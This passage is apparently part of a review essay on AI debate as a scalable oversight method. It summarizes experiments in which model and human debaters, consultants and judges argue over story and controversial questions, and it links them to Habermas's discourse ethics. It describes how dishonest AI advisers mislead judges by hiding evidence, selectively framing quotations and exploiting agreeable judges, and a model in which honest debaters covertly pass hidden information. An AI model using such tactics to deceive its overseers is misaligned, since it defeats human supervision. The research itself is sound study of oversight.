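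The description was also misleading, because the actual judge, the weaker model Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and did not play the character. The debates lasted three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. In the simultaneous format, each pair of models argued both sides of every question. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their measured beliefs than when they argued against them. Consultants also won more often when they agreed with the side they defended.

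Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the judge's prior beliefs may also explain it. In the simultaneous debates, the judge tended to pick the same position on a question whoever was defending it, in 84.5% of verdicts on average. If only the debaters' skill had mattered, swapping sides would have split the verdicts about evenly. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, although one position may have had better arguments available. If models tend to agree with one another on moral questions, a debater defending its own belief will often be defending the judge's belief too. It would then win more often even if sincerity made no difference to how it argued.

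GPT-5-chat, a different model from the judge, compared the quality of pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against it. Without knowing which was which, it tended to prefer the arguments against the debater's belief, finding them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Yet the positions they defended lost more often before the judge. The judge may have followed the conclusions more than the arguments, the two models may have different standards, or an argument may be clear and full of examples and still be weak. The researchers suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate accounts, as it does in people, but they doubt how far this applies to AI systems.

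The experiment does not show whether the models were sincere in Habermas's sense. It measured how consistently a model gave an answer, which Carro and colleagues themselves call a relatively weak way of assessing belief, and a consistent answer might only be a habit from training. They also could not measure the judge's accuracy, because the questions have no answer key. Even if sincere debaters had a real advantage, a model that was sincerely wrong would have it too, so the advantage would help the judge only when the debater's beliefs were true. The experiment does establish that the sides are not interchangeable for a debater, because assigning a model a position it would not normally take changes how it argues and, before this judge, lowers its chances of winning.

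### Where to apply the ideal

If Habermas's conditions apply to each debater individually, every debate with assigned sides fails them in the same way. A debate in which both sides quote the story accurately would count as no better than one in which both invent passages. The conditions would then be no help in comparing debates, which is the main use they could have here. Applying them to individual debaters would also rule out trials, which Habermas came to accept.

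Habermas's conditions are more useful when applied to the judge's reasons. The judge can accept or reject an answer because of an argument, and the verdict depends on whether that happens. The objection is that one person weighing two speeches leaves out most of what Habermas meant by discourse, in which people try to convince one another and all of them can change their minds.

The objection is more serious for moral questions than for factual ones. Habermas made the validity of moral norms depend partly on agreement among the people they affect, so a single judge could not settle the dilemmas that Carro and colleagues used, however fair the debate. The answer to a factual question, such as whether the captain knew about the leak, doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, so one well-placed judge can be enough.

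The whole procedure matters because the judge's reasons depend on what it allows debaters to present. A judge who carefully weighs an invented quotation is responding to what looks like a reason, but is still deceived. So the sensible standard for a debate is whether its rules make the judge likely to decide for good reasons. Under that standard, debaters can be as partisan as lawyers, but they can't fabricate evidence.

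## Experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

A rule against fabricated evidence works only if someone can check the evidence. To make this possible, several of the main debate experiments have used short stories that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. The debaters support their answers with quotations, and software marks the ones that match the text. The stories are fiction, so judges can seldom guess the answers from general knowledge. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. For each question, the researchers keep only the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

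### Two early null results

The first experiments with these questions found no benefit from debate. Judges had access to the story but too little time to read it. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Freelance writers had argued for each answer in up to 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger for wrong answers, which are harder to defend.

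In different rounds, the workers saw the story alone, the story with quotations, or the story with both quotations and arguments. They did best with the quotations and no arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. On these, the workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% with quotations added, and 72% with both quotations and arguments. The arguments still influenced votes, since an answer's share of the votes rose by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in its argument, although arguments for correct answers were no longer than those for incorrect ones.

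The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in either argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each one. Sixteen judges, the better half of a larger pool, had five minutes for each judgement and could abstain. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, the judges were wrong on 13.7% of questions without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

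Michael and colleagues later suggested some reasons for these failures. Judges may have learned more by skimming the story than from anything the writers told them. The writers never had to defend a claim for longer than one exchange, and the judges could not ask them questions. Michael and colleagues got a better result in their own experiment, but they changed all of these conditions at once, so it is unclear which change mattered.

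### Human debaters and human judges

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Between February and August 2023, they worked on questions that most readers had got wrong in 45 seconds with the story but everyone had got right with unlimited time. The researchers also left out questions that a debater could settle with a single quotation.

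On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted. A round could therefore reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. The judge then shared their current probabilities with the debaters and either ended the debate or gave up 0.05 points to continue it. This penalty discouraged judges from prolonging a debate until they had seen much of the story, but it was small enough that a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from a round that raised their confidence to 92%.

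The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and showed the judges less of the story, 3.5% against 5.8%. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant's unsupported claim is weak evidence, but that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

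Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who gives each answer 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. The judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by doing that. Part of the loss came from the penalty for extra rounds, and part from confident mistakes, which the logarithmic score penalizes heavily.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled. The researchers added consultancy in June, after months of debates, and the group of participants changed over time. When they adjusted for who was judging, the difference remained but only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The participants were also a small group, many of whom knew competitive debating well, and all of them received feedback after each session.

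The advantage of debate disappeared when a 2023 version of GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges. Human consultants assigned the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it was assigned the wrong answer and only 74% if it was assigned the correct one. Michael and colleagues think that once a clumsy lie was exposed, the judge could tell which side GPT-4 had been assigned. If so, judges reached some of these correct verdicts by assessing the speaker, with little use of evidence from the story.

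### What went wrong when judges erred

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes, often more than one. In 46% of these debates, the debater with the correct answer failed to use important evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In consultancies, the most common cause, at 52%, was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

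A consultant can hide evidence by quoting only the passages that suit them and, when the judge asks for others, replying that the story contains none. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters will overlook less. They expect consultancy to get worse as consultants become more skilled, because dishonest consultants will hide more. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

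The researchers attributed only 8% of the errors in each condition to rhetoric and style, or roughly two of about 25 wrong verdicts. This is weak evidence that rhetoric matters little. Judges may not know what swayed them, and the researchers examined only wrong verdicts. If an honest debater won by writing more fluently, the researchers counted the verdict as correct and did not look for a cause.

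### Model debaters and human judges

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo, a late-2023 model, and got better debates. Each debate lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, or 300 for a consultant. A tool compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified, and judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

The researchers hired 30 judges and kept 21 after a trial period, choosing those who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. They avoided selecting judges by accuracy, which would have required the answer key. In the main test, which began in December 2023, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies.

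Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, which suggests that some answers were guessable. This figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between it and judges' accuracy with debate is approximate. The comparison also favours debate because, as *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) notes, an unaided judge gets less information than one who reads quotations from the hidden text. Comparing debate with consultancy is more informative because judges read quotations in both.

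In one version of the debates, the judge could comment or ask questions between rounds, but this made no difference to accuracy. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions let judges direct the debaters to whatever they are unsure about. Perhaps the opposing debater had already raised the points a sensible judge would ask about, or two opportunities to ask were too few. Habermas counted the chance to question among the conditions of a fair discussion, so it may be worth having even if it does not improve accuracy.

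### Whether judges knew when they were right

Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. In both experiments, human judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies. Khan and colleagues found that judges of debates tended to be underconfident. Discarding every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% sure left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Michael and colleagues found that judges were overconfident when they were most certain. When judges were at least 95% confident after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time.

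In these debates, confident verdicts were more accurate than hesitant ones. This calibration bears on whether judges were coerced, because people who have been manipulated often feel convinced. If debaters had won mainly with tricks that produced conviction regardless of the truth, confident verdicts should have been no more accurate than the rest.

Khan and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges on the same question. When they pooled six judges and gave more weight to the more confident ones, accuracy in debates rose to as much as 98%. Pooling would not have corrected errors caused by an influence that misled every judge in the same way, so most of the errors probably had other causes. The gain could have come from making up for lapses by individual judges or for weak performances by honest debaters, and Khan and colleagues leave this question open.

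### Persuasiveness and accuracy

"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" (Khan et al.) takes its title from a finding in experiments with model judges. To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model write several versions of each argument, often 16, and had a second model pick the version most likely to win. Like the judge, the second model had not read the story. In some cases, the debater also revised its argument in response to criticism. Khan and colleagues used these methods to make 20 debaters from four models, and rated them in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

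Debaters with higher Elo ratings had a greater advantage when they defended the correct answer. The judge was also more accurate when these debaters debated copies of themselves. In consultancy, however, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With the most persuasive versions of GPT-4-Turbo, model judges were right in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies, compared with 48% without help.

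Simple arithmetic explains much of the decline in consultancy. Let *h* be the share of judges convinced by a consultant with the correct answer, and *d* the share convinced by a consultant with the incorrect answer. Each kind of consultant appears half the time, so:

persuasiveness = (*h* + *d*) / 2

judge accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *d*) / 2

Suppose that *h* is 90% and *d* is 40%. The consultants' persuasiveness is then 65% and the judge's accuracy is 75%. If selection raises *h* to 95% and *d* to 85%, persuasiveness rises to 90% but accuracy falls to 55%. Consultants with the correct answer have little room to improve, so most of the gain goes to those with the incorrect answer. Khan and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Developers had trained these models to be honest, so the models argued badly for false answers until selection found better ways to do so.

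In a debate, both sides benefit from the selection. If each debater learns to sound more confident, the judge hears two confident debaters, and the tone favours neither. A debater can gain an advantage only with something its opponent lacks, and in these stories the debater with the correct answer usually has better passages to quote. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate it.

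The consultancy result is also partly due to the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) point out in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Julian Michael, in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called it "way too exploitable". He and his co-authors therefore trained a less agreeable judge on verdicts that people had given in the earlier experiments. They then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against itself. With the new judge, accuracy in debate still improved, rising by 4 percentage points over the course of the training. Accuracy did not change when they trained the same model as a consultant, so the earlier harm from consultancy did not recur.

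Later results with model judges on the same kind of question give the link less support. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable judges did better, but that more capable debaters were no more or less successful against them. This suggests that judges are not misled more by stronger debaters, but do not learn more from them either.

There is little evidence from human judges. Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates in which a weaker model, either Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5, argued against a copy of itself. People were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the link between persuasiveness and accuracy predicts, but the questions were different. People also did about equally well with both weaker models, even though model judges had rated the two 139 points apart in persuasiveness and Claude 2.1 only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues therefore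 think that people and models differ in what persuades them, and a trend measured with one may not hold for the other.

The results of Michael and colleagues fit the same pattern. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled human debaters raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debates and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancies. However, neither change was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than persuasiveness.

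### Quotations against arguments

Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to debates in which debaters can present verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and the judge could not check it. They tested this with a model judge by letting the debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, apparently because it let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away.

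The workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues also did best with quotations and no arguments. That experiment used hurried people who could search the story, and the other used a model that could not see it, so the agreement between them is worth taking seriously. In a survey answered by 16 of the human judges of the debates by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

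The debaters' replies to each other seem to have mattered less than the quotations, at least when the debaters were models. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge arguments for both answers, written by consultants who had not seen each other's work. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in real debates and 68% with a single consultant. Either the models refuted each other badly or the judge gained little from their refutations. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds.

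These judges benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers together, whereas Irving and colleagues had expected refutation to decide debates. Refutation may have helped the judges more in the debates between people, whom they rated as better than GPT-4 at engaging with their opponents' arguments.

### How far a quotation is a reason the judge can check

Debaters with assigned sides break Habermas's rule of sincerity, but when a quotation is verified, the judge can be sure that the words appear in the story, whoever presents them and for whatever purpose. In this limited respect, the judge has a reason that they can check for themselves.

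The tool does not check what the words mean in context. One question in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues is about the main aim of an alien ship that has captured some people. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer with the correct answer used it to show that the ship wants to deliver them to its masters unharmed. The other writer argued that the masters must be bounty hunters, who would want their captives in good condition. One counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which is true, but no quotation can prove it.

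A judge who cannot see the story would have to decide whom to believe. An opponent is still useful, because the judge can ask the debater who says there are bounty hunters to quote a passage that mentions them. Failure to quote one is evidence against that debater, but only if the debater knows the story well enough to find such a passage and has room to quote it.

The tool also does not check what a debater has left out. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that debaters who make only accurate claims can still choose which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order, even when their debates end in correct verdicts. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and loses if its opponent exposes a report as too inaccurate. The debater can adjust each report slightly within the permitted error to reveal information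 about a second matter that the judge was not asked to decide, without noticeably reducing its chance of winning. The amount of information revealed can grow with the number of rounds.

The model is abstract, but debaters have the same freedom when they argue about stories. A debater could truthfully establish that a captain knew about a leak while choosing passages that make the judge think he was a coward. The experiments scored judges only on the disputed question and did not test what else they came to believe.

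### What the story experiments say about the better argument

In most disputes, nobody knows what people would conclude if they had all the relevant information and enough time, so the critic in Habermas's theory has to reconstruct it. In these experiments, the researchers already knew, because they used only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer. Judge accuracy therefore measures how often a judge who saw a few quotations reached the same conclusion as people who had read the whole story. That is a better standard than agreement with an answer key, although the readers had not discussed the questions with one another.

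By this standard, debate did well, most clearly because it made evidence harder to hide. The story contained the decisive passages in both conditions, but judges often never saw them when a consultant had a reason to leave them out. Among the errors that Khan and colleagues examined, 74% of those in consultancies involved a judge who could not extract key evidence, while 67% of those in debates involved poor quotations from the debater with the correct answer. In Habermas's terms, the opponent mainly prevented relevant contributions from being excluded. The experiments did not vary style while keeping the quotations the same, so they do not show whether the judges also resisted eloquence.

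Several features of the task made it easier for the better argument to win. Each question had one right answer, and the debaters could usually support it with a few sentences of text. Even so, Khan and colleagues judged that the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation in 26% of wrong debate verdicts. Such cases would be more common in disputes about a large scientific literature, or about knowledge that an expert cannot easily put into words. Also, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having more information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that debate does not consistently beat judges who answer alone when the debaters and the judge can see the same material.

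The main experiments used model debaters from 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than the systems of late 2026. Some of the judges' success came from the debaters being bad at lying, and developers cannot count on newer models to be as bad at it. The judges also usually had no prior opinion to overcome. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

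## Experiments with judges who already hold a view

Judges who had never read the stories had no opinion to give up, but Michael and colleagues warned that debate might work differently on political, ethical or ideologically charged questions, where judges already hold strong views. Such judges are prone to favour information that fits what they already believe, which is called confirmation bias. They may reject a good argument because they dislike its conclusion, or accept a poor one because they already agreed with it. In either case something besides the better argument has influenced the verdict, which may or may not mean that the verdict was coerced.

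### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, looked for judges who already disagreed with one another. They screened 650 people on the recruitment platform Prolific and kept 68, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

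A judge first marked the claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant. GPT-4o played all of these roles and had reference sources to cite. The judge could ask questions during the rounds and gave a second verdict at the end. A session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind.

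| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start. A person's general outlook on the pandemic is evidently a poor predictor of whether they will judge a specific claim about mask fabrics correctly. The experiment therefore tested judges who already had opinions, most of which were correct.

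Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points among sceptics, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by the same seven points, so the gap came from consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. That contrast is tentative, because a statistical model that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person found no significant difference between the groups in either condition. The comparison between debate and consultancy is also slightly inexact, because not every participant seems to have judged both. Participants averaged 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 judged any debates.

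Debate's advantage came mostly from keeping correct judges from being talked out of their answers. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. They switched from wrong to right in about 15% of both, so a debate opponent didn't help them discover their mistakes any more often than a lone consultant did. For sceptics, the pattern of changes was similar in the two conditions.

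The most important judges here are those who were confident in a wrong answer. Among judges who began wrong with a confidence of 70 or more, a third ended up right after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, which uses a single adviser. This difference could easily be due to chance. Most confident mistakes remained after debate, and there is no evidence in the data that debate corrects them better than consultancy does.

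### How far persuasion works without the truth

Consultancy shows how persuasive an argument for a false claim can be when nobody answers it. The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so they could sort the sessions by whether the judge's initial view was correct and whether the consultant argued for the correct answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
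|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Incorrect | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Correct | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the correct answer persuaded 74.7% of the judges who began with the wrong one. A consultant arguing for an incorrect answer persuaded 50.7% of the judges who began with the right one, while the other 49.3% kept their answer. The 24-point difference is a rough estimate of how much being correct helped the model persuade a judge who disagreed with it. The 50.7% measures how often persuasion worked without that advantage.

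Some judges would have changed their minds whatever the consultant argued, and the remaining rows give an idea of how many. When the consultant agreed with them, 10.4% of the judges who began right still switched, as did 18.9% of those who began wrong. Wrong answers were therefore less stable to start with, which inflates the 24-point gap. If one subtracts this background switching, opposition from a correct consultant moved an extra 55.8% of judges and opposition from an incorrect one 40.3%, which reduces the advantage of being correct to about 15 points. With this many sessions, the margin of error on that figure is about 16 points either way, so the true advantage might be zero.

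Better arguments account for only part of this pull, whatever its size. A correct consultant probably had better sources to cite, which is the kind of advantage Habermas had in mind. But GPT-4o may also argue less well for claims that conflict with what it learned in training, and judges may have found true claims more plausible regardless of the arguments.

The same table shows why consultancy did not change accuracy. Across all sessions, judges ended on the consultant's side 84% of the time when the consultant was correct and 63% of the time when it was not. The consultant's persuasiveness was therefore about 73%, while judge accuracy was 60%. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. An incorrect consultant persuaded 60.5% of the mainstream judges who began with the right answer to switch, compared with 39.1% among sceptics. Perhaps people who trust scientific sources are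 also more willing to trust an adviser that cites them, but the experiment did not test this.

### Confidence, tactics and climate

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than this baseline, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse. They were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence.

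This is less reassuring than the calibration in the story experiments, where judges of model debates tended to be underconfident. People who bring an opinion to a debate may keep their initial confidence. Debate still moved confidence in the right direction. Both groups gained about 15 points from debates on a measure that counts confidence in a correct answer as positive and confidence in an incorrect one as negative. After consultancies, sceptics gained 7 points, which was not significant, and mainstream judges lost 13.

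The researchers also asked two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to classify the methods of persuasion in the transcripts. In both models' classifications, citing conflicting evidence was the most common method, and it was more common in debates than in consultancies. Attempts to build rapport, arouse empathy or tell stories were rare. These classifications describe the form of the arguments, not what persuaded the judges. An incorrect consultant who changed the minds of half of the correct judges by citing evidence had presumably cited it selectively or misread it, which a classification of methods would not show.

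In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o judged the debates while playing people with the participants' demographic traits and beliefs. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew whom they were addressing and 77.3% when they did not. Both debaters had this knowledge, which could have helped a manipulator, but it made almost no difference to accuracy. Comparing these judges with people is less informative, because a model playing a sceptic still has whatever it learned about COVID-19 in training.

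The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used only model judges for claims about climate change. The NeurIPS conference version adds human judges for the climate claims and reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects. Since the lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, the lead on climate was presumably nearer 4. Debate led on both subjects, but the size of the effect seems to vary a good deal with the topic.

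### Judges who begin with a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, so that more judges would start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They also asked participants for a more general belief about the topic, and balanced each condition so that about half held a false one. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to think that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market.

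The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than any the earlier experiments had used. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. There was no hidden text and no tool to verify quotations, so the debaters' advantage came from their greater capability, including what they had learned in training. The experiment involved 507 people across five conditions, and each person judged only one topic, so nothing they learned in one debate could affect their judgment of another.

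Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages for debate fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. With so few judges, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so this condition alone doesn't establish that they ended up better than chance, although they did improve. They also began below 50%, and a group that begins there will tend to improve if some of its members simply guess again. The judges in consultancy began at about 50%, so guessing again would not tend to raise their accuracy.

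People in two other conditions also read a debate and gave their own verdict before a group discussion, so their verdicts can be counted too. Both groups started near chance. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither change was significant alone. The reported percentages fit groups of 127 and 105. Combining all three groups gives 324 people, of whom 48% were right before the debate and 59% after it, with an interval of roughly 53% to 64%. Debate therefore probably helped these judges, by about ten points.

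That is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported for human judges, probably in part because the tasks differed. Their judges could read verified quotations from a story, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges had only two confident accounts of an unfamiliar technology and could not check either. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them, so a few "wrong" verdicts may have been defensible.

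One group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. After the debate about supersonic policy, for example, they might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had understood that supersonic airliners existed should get this right. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for judges who answered the question they had read about, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction carried over. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points. The test was too small to show whether the debate had changed judges' understanding of the subject or only their answer to the question debated.

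As in the story experiments, judges' confidence after a debate somewhat predicted whether their verdicts were correct. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61% to 74% when they counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence.

### When both sides have an advocate

Weaker models did not consistently benefit from the same debates. With no instructions about what to believe, they already answered most of the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

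The researchers then instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when it started from a true belief, and lowered it from 13% to 8% when it started from a false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with a true starting belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with a false one.

This resembles what psychologists call biased assimilation, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute read the same mixed evidence and each become more convinced of their own view. In a debate, every judge hears an articulate case for what they already believe, which they don't hear from a consultant arguing the opposite side. On this account, debate protects judges' existing beliefs whether or not they are true, and it improves accuracy over consultancy mainly when most judges start out right.

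The human results only partly fit. Rahman and colleagues' judges changed their answers less often in debates than in consultancies, but among mainstream judges the reduction was almost entirely in harmful changes. This selectivity suggests that people were weighing the arguments. Carro and colleagues' human judges moved towards the truth even though many started from a false belief. The model result also varies between judges, since debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20% when it started from a false belief. The models were also instructed both to stay in character and to change their minds for strong reasons, so a model that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

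### Beliefs about the adviser

A judge with no opinion on the question may still have an opinion about whoever is answering it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people who had good reason to trust a model. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer with its explanation, and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

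Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list made no difference overall. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Someone who adopted GPT-4's answer every time, without doing any research, would have been right 75% of the time.

After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, although their confidence in those rose less. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that since no information disputed the model's answer, it had to be correct.

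Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time, and that a search would expose 30% of its mistakes and never cast doubt on a correct answer. Someone who searches and finds nothing should then raise their confidence to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7), or 81%. They should do this even when the answer is wrong, because they cannot tell that it is. If the search could not have exposed any mistakes, their confidence should stay at 75%. People become overconfident when they overrate their own search, and these participants had reason to doubt theirs. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

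An opposing debater could help here, because a judge has more reason to trust a claim that survives an expert opponent's scrutiny than one that survives 20 minutes of searching by a layperson. Recchia and colleagues did not test this in their main experiment. In a preliminary one, with 192 people and an older model, participants who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. Reading both arguments may have helped people match the model, but they did not outperform it.

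They also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a model did better than people or the model alone. That result had looked like evidence that people can question a model and tell its good answers from its bad ones. Recchia and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for the part of the experiment that used factual exam questions. People may have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

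Deferring to a model can make a person much more accurate. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives an expected score of 55%. Suppose also that the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person uses their own answer when they know it and the model's answer otherwise, they will score 40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%, or 76%. This is higher than the person's 55% or the model's 60%, even though the person hasn't detected any errors in what the model said.

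In the transcripts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where people had too little time to read the text and would rarely have known the answer themselves.

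Deference is a problem for the debate experiments too, because comparing debate with consultancy hides how well deference can work. If a consultant is wrong half the time, deferring to it is useless, so any judge who thinks independently will look good by comparison. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges more than open consultancy, where a frontier model advises them and chooses which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues' figures suggest that open consultancy would be hard to beat. A person advised by Claude Sonnet 4 could have copied its unaided answers and been right about 85% of the time, whereas people who read the debates were right 58% of the time.

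However, a supervisor who always defers cannot catch the model's errors or lies, and catching them is the purpose of supervision. The most useful figure would therefore be the supervisor's accuracy on questions the model itself answers wrongly, but few experiments report it. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, including Recchia, 2026) turned to debates with several rounds, which had yet to be examined.

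### Juries

When one person judges a debate, that person's biases directly affect the verdict. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries could limit the damage. Carro and colleagues describe this argument and investigate several of the questions it leaves open.

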